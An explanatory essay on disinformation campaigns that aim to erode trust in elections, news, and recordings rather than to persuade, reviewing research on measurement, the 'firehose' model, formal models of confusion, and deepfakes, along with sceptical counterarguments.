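# Attacks That Aim to Destroy Trust in Institutions Rather Than to Persuade

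## What an attack on trust is and how its effects are measured

An attack on trust is an operation that succeeds when people lose confidence in a source, an institution or a way of checking facts, whether or not they adopt a new belief. A persuasion attack succeeds when people come to hold a particular belief that the attacker chose. Research on disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose, mostly measures whether people believe the falsehood. But an attack on trust can succeed even if hardly anyone believes it, because the attacker gains if the public stops believing accurate news reports, certified vote counts, inspectors' findings or genuine videos. A survey that finds few believers in a fake story therefore suggests that the story persuaded few people, but it is very weak evidence about whether the story damaged trust.

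### A forged video of torn ballots

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the US presidential election, a video spread on social media that appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots and tearing up the ones for Donald Trump. The video was fake, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that even the envelopes were the wrong colour. Fortune (2024) reported that members of the public alerted the authorities, and that local election officials and police debunked the video within three hours. The next day ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in blaming Russian actors. A media forensics expert told PolitiFact that the video was the work of Storm-1516, the researchers' name for a Russian network that stages fake videos.

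If the makers of the clip wanted to persuade, they needed viewers to believe that a worker in Bucks County destroyed Trump ballots, and the quick debunking hurt that effort because anyone who accepts the correction drops the belief. If they wanted to create doubt, they could succeed without convincing anyone of the claim. A viewer might half-remember the clip and conclude that nobody really knows what goes on in a counting room. Another might accept the correction in full, and so hold no false belief about Bucks County, but reason that if anyone can forge footage of a count, the county's own footage proves nothing either. How many people react this way has to be measured, and can't be determined from this example.

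The agencies judged that the video was meant to create doubt, as part of an effort "to raise unfounded questions about the integrity of the US election", and expected more such material in the weeks after the vote. Their attribution rests partly on unpublished intelligence, and an attacker's goal is harder to observe than its identity. The same network, Storm-1516, also uses ordinary persuasion. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that researchers tied the network to two fraudulent videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate. In the same article, Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked such campaigns for years, said that Russia's main issue is Ukraine. Doubt about American elections may therefore be a means to another end, and one clip can both create doubt and persuade.

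Attacks on trust overlap with persuasion attacks, but the two fail under different conditions. Distrust is itself a belief ("election officials cheat"), so an attack on trust can be seen as persuasion with a broader message. Persuasion attacks also often reduce trust in institutions, since a person who falls for the Bucks County story will normally trust the county less. But a persuasion attack fails if people don't believe its chosen claim, while an attack on trust can use claims that contradict one another (workers tore up the ballots, hackers switched the votes, the footage of the honest count is a fake), and refuting one doesn't refute the rest. It can also work on people who end up believing nothing in particular.

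Not every fall in trust is damage. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites mainstream coverage of Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and scientific misconduct, as cases where respected institutions earned some scepticism. It warns that coarse attempts to raise trust may produce uncritical trust. The sensible standard is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a source is. A reporter who exposes real ballot tampering lowers confidence in a county's elections but improves calibration, whereas the forged Bucks County video made calibration worse if it lowered confidence.

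### What changes when the goal is doubt

Security engineers plan their defences around a threat model, which describes a system's weak points, who might attack it and how. In *Tactics, Threats & Targets*, Mirza, Begum and colleagues applied this method to disinformation after interviewing 22 fact-checkers, journalists, platform staff and other specialists from 19 organisations. Many of them had no structured way to judge how severe a campaign was. The resulting model covers threat actors, targets, attack patterns and channels. To compare campaigns that aim to persuade with those that aim to create doubt, it helps to group patterns and channels as "means" and to add the goal and the test of success.

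| Entry | Persuasion attack | Attack on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with a particular claim to sell | Anyone who gains when people can't settle what happened |
| Goal | People believe the chosen claim | People lose confidence in a source or a check |
| Target | An audience's view of a topic | An institution or tool, through the people who rely on it |
| Means | One story, kept consistent and plausible | Many stories, which may conflict; crude fakes; real mistakes blown out of proportion |
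| Test of success | More people believe the claim than otherwise would | Fewer people accept true content or rely on the institution than otherwise would |

The range of possible attackers widens the most when the aim is to destroy trust rather than to persuade. A foreign state with no favourite candidate can benefit from doubt, and so can a losing candidate or a company facing an unwelcome scientific finding. A politician caught on tape can also benefit by falsely calling the tape a fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. The methods become easier too. A forgery still shows people that forgeries exist even if everyone spots it, and flooding, which means producing more material than audiences or checkers can sort, does not require any single item to be convincing.

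Success is harder to measure when an attack aims to lower trust rather than to persuade, and this is mainly a problem for defenders. It is easy to ask people whether they believe that a worker tore up ballots. But to show that an operation lowered trust, a researcher must estimate what trust would have been without it, which is difficult because trust falls for many reasons, some of them good.

The natural targets are institutions that people rely on for facts they can't check themselves. News media report events that most of the public did not attend. Election bodies count votes that no citizen could count alone, and courts settle disputed facts under rules of evidence. Scientific and arms inspectors enter laboratories and military sites closed to everyone else. Fact-checkers compare public claims with the record. These institutions also confirm one another's findings. In Bucks County the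 correction came from the election board, the police, federal agencies and the press, and someone who distrusted all four would have had no trusted source for it.

Tools that authenticate media can also be targets. Detectors estimate whether a recording is synthetic, and provenance records, often cryptographically signed, show where a piece of media came from and how it was edited. An attacker who discredits such a tool weakens every newsroom, court or election office that depends on it. A few false alarms, in which a detector marks authentic content as fake, may be enough to start discrediting it.

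### Four outcomes that studies often mix

"Did the video work?" could mean at least four things:

1. Do people believe the claim, that a worker destroyed Trump ballots?
2. Do people still believe true content, such as an accurate report that the county counted properly, or genuine footage of the count?
3. How much confidence in the election board do people express when a pollster asks?
4. What do people do? They may vote or stay home, read the local paper or drop it, accept the result or not.

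Belief, trust and behaviour don't always change together. A person can laugh at the video and still report low confidence in the board, or report low confidence and still vote in every election. Tay and colleagues point out that a cause can change one outcome while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. They imagine Democrats getting better at spotting misinformation from Republicans, and Republicans getting better at spotting it from Democrats. Beliefs become more accurate, but each side's opinion of the other may get worse. They also complain that the field relies on questionnaires and seldom measures behaviour. That gap matters here because a survey of beliefs would not show whether an attack changed turnout. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat-intelligence company Alethea, told NPR that Russian posts in the last stretch of a campaign are meant less to shape voters' views than to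 affect turnout by stirring anger or fear.

Researchers have left out belief in true content more often than any other outcome. In many experiments, they show participants only false headlines and count any drop in belief as a success. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why this is misleading. Disbelieving true news is itself harmful, since someone who rejects accurate reports that a vaccine works may well believe that it doesn't. True news is also far more common than false news, so a general rise in suspicion mostly affects true items. And someone who rejects a false headline may be rejecting headlines in general, whether true or false. The paper adds that some disinformation campaigns may aim to cause this widespread disbelief. If so, researchers who test only false items would count an attacker's success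 as a public benefit.

Guay and colleagues recommend showing people both true and false items and measuring discernment, which is how well people tell them apart. The usual score is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. They also recommend reporting the ratings of true and false items separately, because a treatment that raises belief in everything can produce the same discernment score as one that lowers belief in everything.

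### Discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes more cleanly between a reader's skill at telling true news from false and their general suspicion. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies the theory to news. Each item seems more or less believable to a reader. True items seem more believable than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves. The reader sets a threshold of believability and accepts every item above it.

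Let H be the share of true items that the reader accepts and F the share of false items that the reader accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes +1 and about 16% becomes −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It measures discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. It measures response bias, a general lean toward answering "true" or "false" that is separate from discernment. Zero is neutral, a negative c means a lean toward "true", and a positive c means a lean toward "false". Someone who accepts 99% of true items and 1% of false ones has a d′ of 4.65 and a c of zero. Someone who believes almost nothing, accepting 1% of both, has a d′ of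 zero and a c of +2.33.

An attack on trust could raise c by making people more suspicious of everything, or lower d′ by taking away the cues they used to tell real footage from forged.

The following example, with invented figures, shows why both numbers matter and why they are still not enough. Suppose researchers test people before and after a warning about fake election videos, then apply the results to a feed of 1,900 true items and 100 false ones.

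| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 80% | 75% |
| False items accepted (F) | 40% | 30% |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.20 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| True items rejected, of 1,900 | 380 | 475 |
| False items accepted, of 100 | 40 | 30 |

For the first column, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.095, and minus half their sum gives a c of −0.29. The warning worked by the standard of discernment, because people got better at telling true from false. They also got more suspicious, although they still lean slightly toward "true". In the feed, they accept 10 fewer falsehoods but reject 95 more truths, so total mistakes rise from 420 to 505.

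Whether the warning was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, not just how many there are. Someone who believed all 2,000 items would make only 100 mistakes, but nobody recommends doing that. On these numbers, the warning would be worthwhile only if accepting one false item did at least as much harm as rejecting nine or ten true ones. The result also depends on the mix of true and false items. With two true items for every false one, the warning would prevent as many mistakes as it caused, and with a larger share of true items it would cause more than it prevented. Many experiments show people equal numbers of each, which makes a warning like this one look better than it would in a feed where most items are true.

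Researchers disagree about how to compute discernment. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) object to subtracting average ratings because the result depends on how people use the rating scale. After moving from Canada to Britain, Higham had to re-mark a batch of essays because his usual average of about 70% was far too generous there. His opinion of the essays hadn't changed, only the mark he gave each level of quality. In a simulation with skill held constant on a seven-point scale, the difference score ranged from about 1.0 to 2.2 depending only on where people placed their cut-offs. The same problem has a smaller effect in the example of the invented warning, where the gap between H and F grows from 40 to 45 points and the shift in threshold alone would have produced about 1.5 of those 5 points.

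Discernment can be measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A reanalysis applied this measure to an experiment on *Bad News*, a game meant to teach players to recognise fake news. The original researchers had found that ratings fell for both true and fake posts, but fell more for the fake ones, and had interpreted this as better discernment. In the reanalysis, AUC barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83, while a measure of response bias rose from 0.11 to 0.25, which suggests that players had become more suspicious of posts in general but hardly better at telling true from fake.

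Higham and colleagues seem right about skill. But AUC is designed to exclude the threshold at which people accept an item as true, and that threshold is what an attack on trust is most likely to change. A study that reported only AUC could therefore miss the damage completely. The safest practice is to report a bias-free measure of skill, a measure of bias, and the share of true items that people accept.

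Many published studies report only average ratings, from which d′ and c can't be calculated. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) instead uses a "skepticism bias", which is people's error in rating true items minus their error in rating false ones. In the invented example, this rises from −20 points to −5. Where raw data were available, the paper's main findings also held with d′ and c.

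A single average can also hide who has become suspicious. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, separate the general threshold from myside bias, where people set a lower threshold for believing claims that suit their side than for claims that don't. An attack on an election office might make only one party's voters more sceptical of official statements, and the overall c would then understate the damage among those voters. The meaning of c's sign also depends on how a study codes its items. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* treats false news as the signal, so its c of −0.23 means a lean toward "false". Participants correctly identified 79% of false items but only 47% of true ones, though these figures are rough because the test had only two false items.

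The same distinction between threshold and skill applies to AI systems that judge claims. *Beyond Belief* (2026) covers three open-weight language models and a range of warnings and "prebunking" messages, which expose a model to examples of misinformation in advance. Most of these interventions changed the threshold more than the skill. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, several of them, including messages on unrelated subjects, raised the threshold c by about 0.3 but changed AUC by less than 0.005. Some did improve skill, such as a bare forewarning that raised AUC by 0.061 on Gemma-2-27B. On that same model, however, one set of machine-generated examples lowered AUC by 0.072. Because it also led the model to rate generated items as less credible, it would have counted as a success in a test with only false items.

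## The case that destroying trust is cheaper than changing minds

An attacker who only wants people to doubt can skip most of the work of persuasion, since no single claim has to be plausible, fit with the others or survive a fact-check. This difference in effort is central to the argument that the main danger from disinformation is lost trust rather than false belief. Defence researchers, political scientists, economists and philosophers have each made a version of this argument. None has measured whether lowering trust takes fewer resources than persuading people, so that claim rests on theory. But the theory is fairly good, and parts of it are precise enough to check by hand.

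### The firehose of falsehood

*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known description of the method. It traces a change in Russian propaganda that began with the 2008 war in Georgia, if not earlier, and continued through the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in Ukraine and Syria. The model has four features: a high volume of messages over many channels; rapid, continuous and repetitive delivery; no regard for the truth; and no attempt at consistency.

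Dropping consistency saves a lot of money and effort, though it is an odd choice because anyone who wants to persuade is usually advised to be credible and avoid self-contradiction. Nobody has to coordinate the television channel with the fake local news site, or check today's story against yesterday's. If fact-checkers discredit a story, replacing it is cheap and easy.

RAND explains the firehose's success largely through persuasion, though: people are more likely to believe a story that seems to come from several sources, and more likely still if they think many people like them already believe it. Others developed the idea that the firehose might succeed even when people don't believe its stories. The philosopher Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that an attacker can disable public debate without tricking people into any particular falsehood, and only has to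 convince them "not to trust any information source". Once obvious garbage fills the channels, people give up on assessing information critically and believe whatever fits their worldview, which Rini calls a sort of epistemic learned helplessness.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, adds a version that doesn't depend on helplessness. Someone may be quite confident that real science can be told from fake science with enough effort, and still decide that the effort is too much. Flooding adds to that effort because an attacker can produce each item with little work, while every reader who wants the truth has to sort through them.

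### Why the same confusion steadies one government and shakes another

The Russian government spreads a lot of confusion at home, which suggests that confusion isn't simply bad for governments. Political scientist Henry Farrell and computer security specialist Bruce Schneier offer an explanation in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018). They treat a whole country as an information system and draw up a threat model for it.

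Their theory depends on a distinction between common political knowledge, which is the shared understanding of how a political system works and who its actors are, and contested political knowledge, which is what people disagree about, such as how high taxes should be. Democracies and autocracies need different things to be common knowledge. In a democracy, people don't know who will be in charge after the next election, and that uncertainty is useful because it makes parties compete to persuade voters. The competition only works if everyone agrees on how elections run, who the parties are, what they stand for, and that votes count at least roughly. In a stable autocracy, by contrast, everyone has to know who is in charge and will stay in charge, while nobody should know how many people oppose the regime or which groups might join forces against it.

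Farrell and Schneier's *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018) uses Tunisia before the Arab Spring as its example. The government made everyone support the regime in public, so Tunisians who hated it couldn't tell how many others did too. Facebook let them find out, and when an incident sparked a protest, they organised quickly. This increase in shared knowledge hurt the autocracy. A flood of fake parties and planted voices protects the people in power by leaving potential opponents unsure who is genuine.

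In a democracy, the same flood damages the common knowledge that the system needs. Citizens become unsure which of the voices around them are real or whether votes were counted honestly, and they start to dispute facts they used to share. In a follow-up, *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier name three mechanisms at risk: voting, the census and the processes through which the public comments on regulations. They point out that attackers may also be able to target public beliefs about these mechanisms. This supports the claim that destroying trust takes fewer resources than changing minds, because an attacker has to get into guarded machines or buildings to change a vote count but needs only a video to make people think someone changed it.

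The theory explains why a foreign state with no favourite candidate would still interfere, and it gives some reason to expect democracies to suffer more. But it doesn't estimate how much shared knowledge a democracy can lose before it stops working, and people in working democracies have always believed some odd things about elections. Farrell and Schneier's remedy is to bolster public confidence in democratic institutions, yet their follow-up lists ways Americans can legally skew elections, including gerrymandering and onerous registration rules. A citizen who trusts the system less after learning about these may simply be judging it more accurately.

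### A model in which nobody is fooled

*Creating Confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which spreading confusion works even when everyone recognizes the attempt.

The model has one politician and many citizens. The politician knows the true state of the world, such as how well the economy is doing. Citizens start with the same expectation about it, and each then receives a private, slightly noisy signal, such as the news that reaches them. Citizens want their actions to suit the true state. The politician wants to prevent this and can spend resources to distort the signals, but can't make a binding promise about how much to distort them. The citizens are rational and understand all of this. The published version, *Creating confusion* (2021), assumes bell-curve distributions and payoffs that depend on squared errors, and proves that the model has only one equilibrium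 in which citizens respond linearly to their signals.

A stripped-down version, in which citizens care only about matching the true state, shows the mechanism. Call the true state θ and the citizens' prior expectation z. Citizen i receives the signal

xᵢ = y + εᵢ

where εᵢ is random noise and y is a value that the politician sets. An honest politician would leave y equal to θ. Moving it away costs c(y − θ)², so c is the price of manipulation. The politician's reward is the citizens' average squared error. Each citizen acts on a weighted average of the signal and the prior expectation, with weight k on the signal. Some calculus then gives the politician's best choice:

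y = (1 − δ)θ + δz, where δ = k(1 − k)/(c − k²)

The politician moves every signal part of the way toward what people already expected. If the economy is doing much worse than people expected, the news makes it look only a bit worse. The number δ is the share of the surprise that the politician removes.

The citizens can work out δ, so they correct for it:

(xᵢ − δz)/(1 − δ) = θ + εᵢ/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the true state plus noise, with no slant, so in this sense the citizens' beliefs are unbiased. But dividing by (1 − δ) to remove the slant also enlarged the noise. If the politician removes half of the surprise, the noise doubles. Each citizen ends up knowing less, and a rational citizen responds by relying less on the corrected signal and more on what everyone thought before.

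Edmond and Lu use the model to interpret social media, which they treat as both giving citizens better raw information and making manipulation easier. The table shows the equilibrium of the simplified version for invented values. The prior uncertainty is 1, so a figure near 1 in the last column means that citizens learned almost nothing from the signals.

| Situation | Precision of raw signal | Cost c | Share of surprise removed (δ) | Uncertainty left |
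|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before social media | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Better signals, same cost | 3 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Better signals, lower cost | 3 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Better signals, very low cost | 3 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Citizens gain a lot when their raw information becomes three times as precise, and a moderate fall in the politician's cost of manipulation, c, offsets only a little of that gain. But once c drops below about 1, citizens know less than they did before social media, and at 0.5 they know hardly more than if they had never looked at the news. Edmond and Lu prove more generally that if the cost falls below a critical threshold, the politician is better off and citizens are worse off, despite their better raw information.

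Confusion works when manipulation costs little, but manipulation can backfire on the politician when its cost stays fairly high and citizens are well coordinated. Citizens expect distortion whether or not it comes, so the politician can't gain by quietly holding back, and may end up spending resources on manipulation that does more harm than good. Edmond and Lu find that such a politician would want to invest in a device that makes manipulation impossible.

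The model matters for the wider argument because the attacker needs to achieve so little. The politician gains even though citizens' beliefs don't, on average, lean the politician's way.

Making public statements easier to fact-check doesn't always make them clearer, either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses a large audience whose members each decide whether to verify the message. It finds that when verification gets easier, the sender does best by being less informative, because more people check a message that would change their beliefs a lot. The paper calls this "confusion as strategy". Under different assumptions about what the sender can commit to, easier checking can lead to more precise messages.

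### How distrust spreads to unrelated subjects

In Edmond and Lu's model, citizens know the signals are distorted and adjust for it without blaming anybody. Real distrust usually has a target, and *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2024) models what happens when a politician gives people a target.

In their model, a politician is either good or bad (competent or not, honest or not), and voters can't observe which. An intellectual elite, which they think of mainly as the news media, receives an informative signal about the politician and reports on it. Because the elite consists of many small outlets, none of which can sway opinion alone, each prefers to report truthfully. The politician can send propaganda claiming that the elite dislikes the politician's ideology and that its members therefore conspire to call the politician incompetent. The claim is false,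 but the propaganda makes some receptive voters believe it is more likely to be true. This is their only irrational step, and they then reason quite carefully about how a conspiring elite would behave.

In equilibrium only bad politicians send the propaganda, since good ones expect praise and have no reason to discredit it. Newspaper criticism can then improve a receptive voter's opinion of the politician, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after the propaganda the voter thinks the conspiracy is as likely as not. If it exists, the politician is good with probability 0.6. If it doesn't, the politician must be bad, because only bad politicians send propaganda. The voter therefore puts the overall probability that the politician is good at 0.30. Now the newspapers criticise the politician. A conspiring elite would always do that, while an honest one, working from an imperfect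 signal, would criticise a bad politician perhaps 80% of the time. The criticism raises the probability of a conspiracy to 0.56, and so the probability that the politician is good rises to 0.33. If the newspapers had praised the politician, the voter would have dropped the conspiracy theory and concluded that the politician was bad.

Szeidl and Szucs use the term "inversion" for when criticism from a discredited source helps the person it targets. More criticism does nothing to repair the source's standing with receptive voters. They offer inversion as an explanation for why Donald Trump's support among Republican voters rose as prosecutors indicted him four times in 2023. They also report evidence that scandals involving Republican House candidates increased donations from Trump-supporting Republicans.

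In an earlier version of the paper, Szeidl and Szucs (2022) found that voters who come to suspect a conspiracy also stop taking the elite's advice on matters that have nothing to do with the politician, such as climate change. The 2024 version explains that a lone journalist or scientist usually gains nothing from lying about the climate, so voters who suspect only individual dishonesty can still believe most of what they hear. But a group that can coordinate might have an interest in almost any subject. The attacker therefore gets a wider effect from the same effort, since one story about one politician also lowers belief in true statements that the politician never mentioned. Policy can get worse as well. In the earlier version, a politician who has undermined the elite avoids policies it recommends, even if they would help everyone, because its praise would make voters suspect that the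 politician had joined the conspiracy.

The model supports only limited conclusions. Szeidl and Szucs concede that they lack direct evidence that politicians' stories caused the false beliefs they describe. The model also assumes that the elite is always honest, so it can't account for distrust that an institution has earned. Still, the earlier version predicts that the tactic should appear in societies where voters and the elite already disagree sharply about something, so an attacker can't create this kind of distrust just anywhere.

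### What a recording is worth

People who distrust newspapers have often been willing to believe audio and video recordings. Two philosophers think deepfakes, which are realistic recordings fabricated with machine learning, put that fallback at risk.

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Harris explains the argument through Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and predators can tell this from their colouring. Some king snakes are harmless but have almost the same colouring. Where both live, a predator learns less from the colouring than it would if only coral snakes had it, even when it is looking at a real coral snake. How much it learns depends on how likely a venomous snake is to have the colouring compared with a harmless one.

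The same sum works for video. Suppose that a viewer thinks it equally likely that a politician did or didn't take a bribe, so the prior is 0.5. If it happened, a video of it would appear with probability 0.8. If it didn't happen, a video that seems to show it would appear anyway with probability f, because somebody faked it. By Bayes' rule, the viewer's belief after seeing a video should be

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × f) = 0.8 / (0.8 + f)

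| Perceived f | Belief after seeing the video | Information in the video (bits) | Belief if no video appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The third column is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the video multiplies the probability of the bribe. When fakes are rare, the video is nearly conclusive. At f = 0.8, a video is just as likely to appear whether or not the politician took the money, so it provides no evidence either way. The last column shows a loss that people tend to overlook. When f is low, the absence of a video is decent evidence of innocence, which protects an honest politician, but that protection also disappears at f = 0.8.

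All three rows can describe the same genuine video. The attacker only has to raise the viewer's estimate of f, without faking this event or getting anyone to believe a fake. Easy ways to do this include releasing crude forgeries that everyone spots, boasting about how good forgeries have become, and calling a few real recordings fake. A forgery meant to persuade mostly affects beliefs about its own subject, whereas a higher f makes every recording the viewer considers similar less convincing. If destroying trust really is easier than changing minds, this is probably the main reason.

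This matters in politics because viewers can start with different priors. Suppose one viewer starts with a 0.1 probability that the politician took the bribe, and another starts with 0.9. If f is 0.02, the video raises these to 0.82 and over 0.99, so both viewers now think the politician took it. If f is 0.4, the probabilities rise only to 0.18 and 0.95, so the viewers still disagree and can go on arguing for years.

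Rini calls the role that recordings play in such disputes the epistemic backstop. Most of what anyone knows about public life comes from testimony, meaning what other people say, and recordings make testimony more reliable in two ways. Sometimes they correct it directly. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until an Oval Office tape proved otherwise, and he resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks, recordings affect testimony indirectly, because people speak more carefully when they know that they might be recorded. After President Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, Trump hinted that there might be tapes of their conversations. Trump turned out to have made none, and many observers counted this in Comey's favour, since Comey had good reason to suspect that a president might be recording him.

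Rini therefore mainly fears that savvy viewers "will come to reflexively distrust all recordings", rather than that they will fall for fakes. A few highly public disputes over whether a recording is real could start this, however each one ends. Recordings would then be only as reliable as the people who made them, as paintings are. They couldn't settle disputes about whom to trust, because someone would have to vouch for them. Witnesses who could dismiss any recording as a deepfake would also have less reason to be careful about what they say.

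Rini considers the obvious objection that public knowledge has survived even though people have known for decades that photographs can be doctored. Stalin's staff retouched pictures long before Photoshop. Rini's most interesting reply is that people have been able to check doubtful photographs against video. When a strange photo of Joe Biden at a rally circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for the video. If people can no longer trust video, they have no similar way to check it.

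Another of Rini's replies is about speed. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign said no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos of it from different angles. In the arithmetic above, two independent videos would raise the confidence of a viewer with f = 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.8. But if one forger can produce both angles overnight, the videos aren't independent, and the second may add almost nothing.

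Rini made these claims in 2020, when deepfakes were not yet very convincing, and admits that they are speculative and somewhat vague. The essay suggested that within a few years people might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers. The Bayesian arithmetic is not speculative, but it only gives what a viewer should believe at a given f. It can't show how far real viewers have raised their f, or whether deepfakes are the reason.

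### Where the case assumes that audiences can't tell good sources from bad

Each of these arguments leaves out much of what people do to find out whom to believe, and each does so at a different point.

The RAND commentary *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016) describes Russia's "firehose" of propaganda as aimed at "ill-informed audiences, foreign and domestic". That may well be accurate, but it also limits how widely the argument applies. Volume is a problem for readers who give every channel similar weight. Someone who follows three outlets with good records and ignores the rest receives very little of the propaganda, however much is produced.

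In Edmond and Lu's model, citizens are fully rational, but the politician can distort every source they have and distorts everyone's signal by the same rule. If each citizen in the table above also had one signal of precision 3 that the politician couldn't distort, their remaining uncertainty could never exceed 0.25, even if manipulation carried no penalty for the politician. That is lower than in any row of the table. The model's results therefore apply when an attacker can reach every source, which fits a country where the government controls most of the media much better than one with an independent press.

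Szeidl and Szucs make a similar assumption about voters. Each voter in their model follows exactly one outlet, and the receptive ones treat the whole elite as a single body that is either honest or crooked. They can't notice that one newspaper has a better record than another. Other voters don't have this problem, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how many voters are receptive, which the model takes as given.

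The Bayesian example assumes a single f for all videos, so the viewer treats a clip from an anonymous account like one from a broadcaster that would lose its reputation over a forgery. A sensible viewer might use 0.4 for the account and 0.02 for the broadcaster, and would end up at 0.67 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Harris makes the same point about the snakes. Mimics confuse a novice but not a snake expert, so the harm always depends on the audience. It also depends on the subject, since a forger has more reason to fake a politician using a slur than a politician uttering a platitude. Fallis seems to agree that sources matter. In an interview for Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, he said that viewers now have to consider where a video came from and whether its content is plausible. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*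 (Habgood-Coote, 2023) goes further and argues that deepfakes look much less worrying once social norms are considered, a view on which people never relied on the camera alone.

If audiences can tell which sources are reliable, a rise in fakes could even have the opposite effect by making a trustworthy publisher more valuable, as a rival model predicts.

The pessimists can reasonably answer that an attacker can also target people's ability to sort sources. The politician in Szeidl and Szucs's model uses propaganda to discredit the people who report the facts, rather than to confuse voters about the facts themselves. A voter who believes the propaganda will rank sources in the wrong order, however carefully they do it. A weaker form of Farrell and Schneier's argument also holds. If half the country trusts one set of outlets and half trusts another, everyone may have a source that feels reliable,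 but the country still has no shared account of who won an election.

Reputation also can't fully replace recordings, because a passer-by with a phone, unlike a broadcaster, has no reputation to vouch for the footage. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States have sometimes let members of marginalised groups confront a public that didn't believe them. Those videos worked because viewers could judge the recording without having to trust the person who made it. If viewers start to believe only footage from sources they already trust, people who film such incidents will again have to rely on strangers taking their word for what happened.

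## The case that the danger is overstated

The arguments that trust is easy to destroy depend on forgeries and large amounts of junk content reaching many people. Several misinformation researchers, including Sacha Altay, Felix Simon, Hugo Mercier and Alberto Acerbi, doubt that this happens. They think that most people rarely see fabricated news and that people are, if anything, too slow to believe true news. Other sceptics add that public alarm about disinformation is itself harmful, and that much distrust has domestic causes. Their case against the fear of mass persuasion is strong, but it is weaker when applied to attacks on trust, because some of their evidence concerns only what people believe.

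### Few people see the fakes

Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) breaks the fear that AI will flood elections with misinformation into three premises: AI helps producers of falsehoods more than producers of reliable news, the extra falsehoods reach people, and they then change something. Simon and Altay grant the first for the sake of argument and mainly dispute the second. People don't read more just because more is available, and voters in a campaign already get more messages than they can take in. Falsehoods were also easy to make long before AI, since anyone can put a misleading caption on an old photograph, and much of what people make goes unnoticed. Extra supply therefore matters only if there is unmet demand. People who consume a lot of misinformation mostly go looking for it. Those who dislike vaccines, for instance, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites.

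Simon and Altay give a similar answer to the argument about flooding. Most people get their news from a few outlets they know, so junk from strangers rarely reaches them. Flooding would be a concern if people didn't know whom to trust and couldn't control what they saw, which is close to the condition Edmond and Lu's model requires. Simon and Altay don't think Western democracies meet that condition. They also suggest that a flood of AI content could raise demand for authentic content, an idea researchers have tested with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

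The third premise conflicts with decades of research showing that mass persuasion is difficult. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and barely affected them. But this is evidence about persuasion, and a voter who ignores 754 ads for a candidate could still come to doubt the vote count. In a more relevant experiment they also cite, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, on opinions of the candidates or on how legitimate people thought the election was. That experiment tested ordinary campaign ads, though, and forged videos of torn ballots may affect people differently.

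The 2024 elections seemed to support the sceptics. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler of the Munich Security Conference (2024) reviewed that year's elections up to September and found no clear sign that AI had swung any of them. Most disinformation was still conventional, such as misleading edits of genuine videos, and it reached a small fraction of voters, most of them already highly partisan.

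Some of the studies that found low exposure covered a single platform, and others counted visits to a list of known disinformation sources. Those counts would not include an AI-generated image that spreads from ordinary accounts, a gap that matters more now than when researchers collected the data.

### What British fact-checkers found in 2026

*What's the harm?* (October 2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. This does not refute the sceptics, because the share of such falsehoods among fact-checks can differ from their share of what people see.

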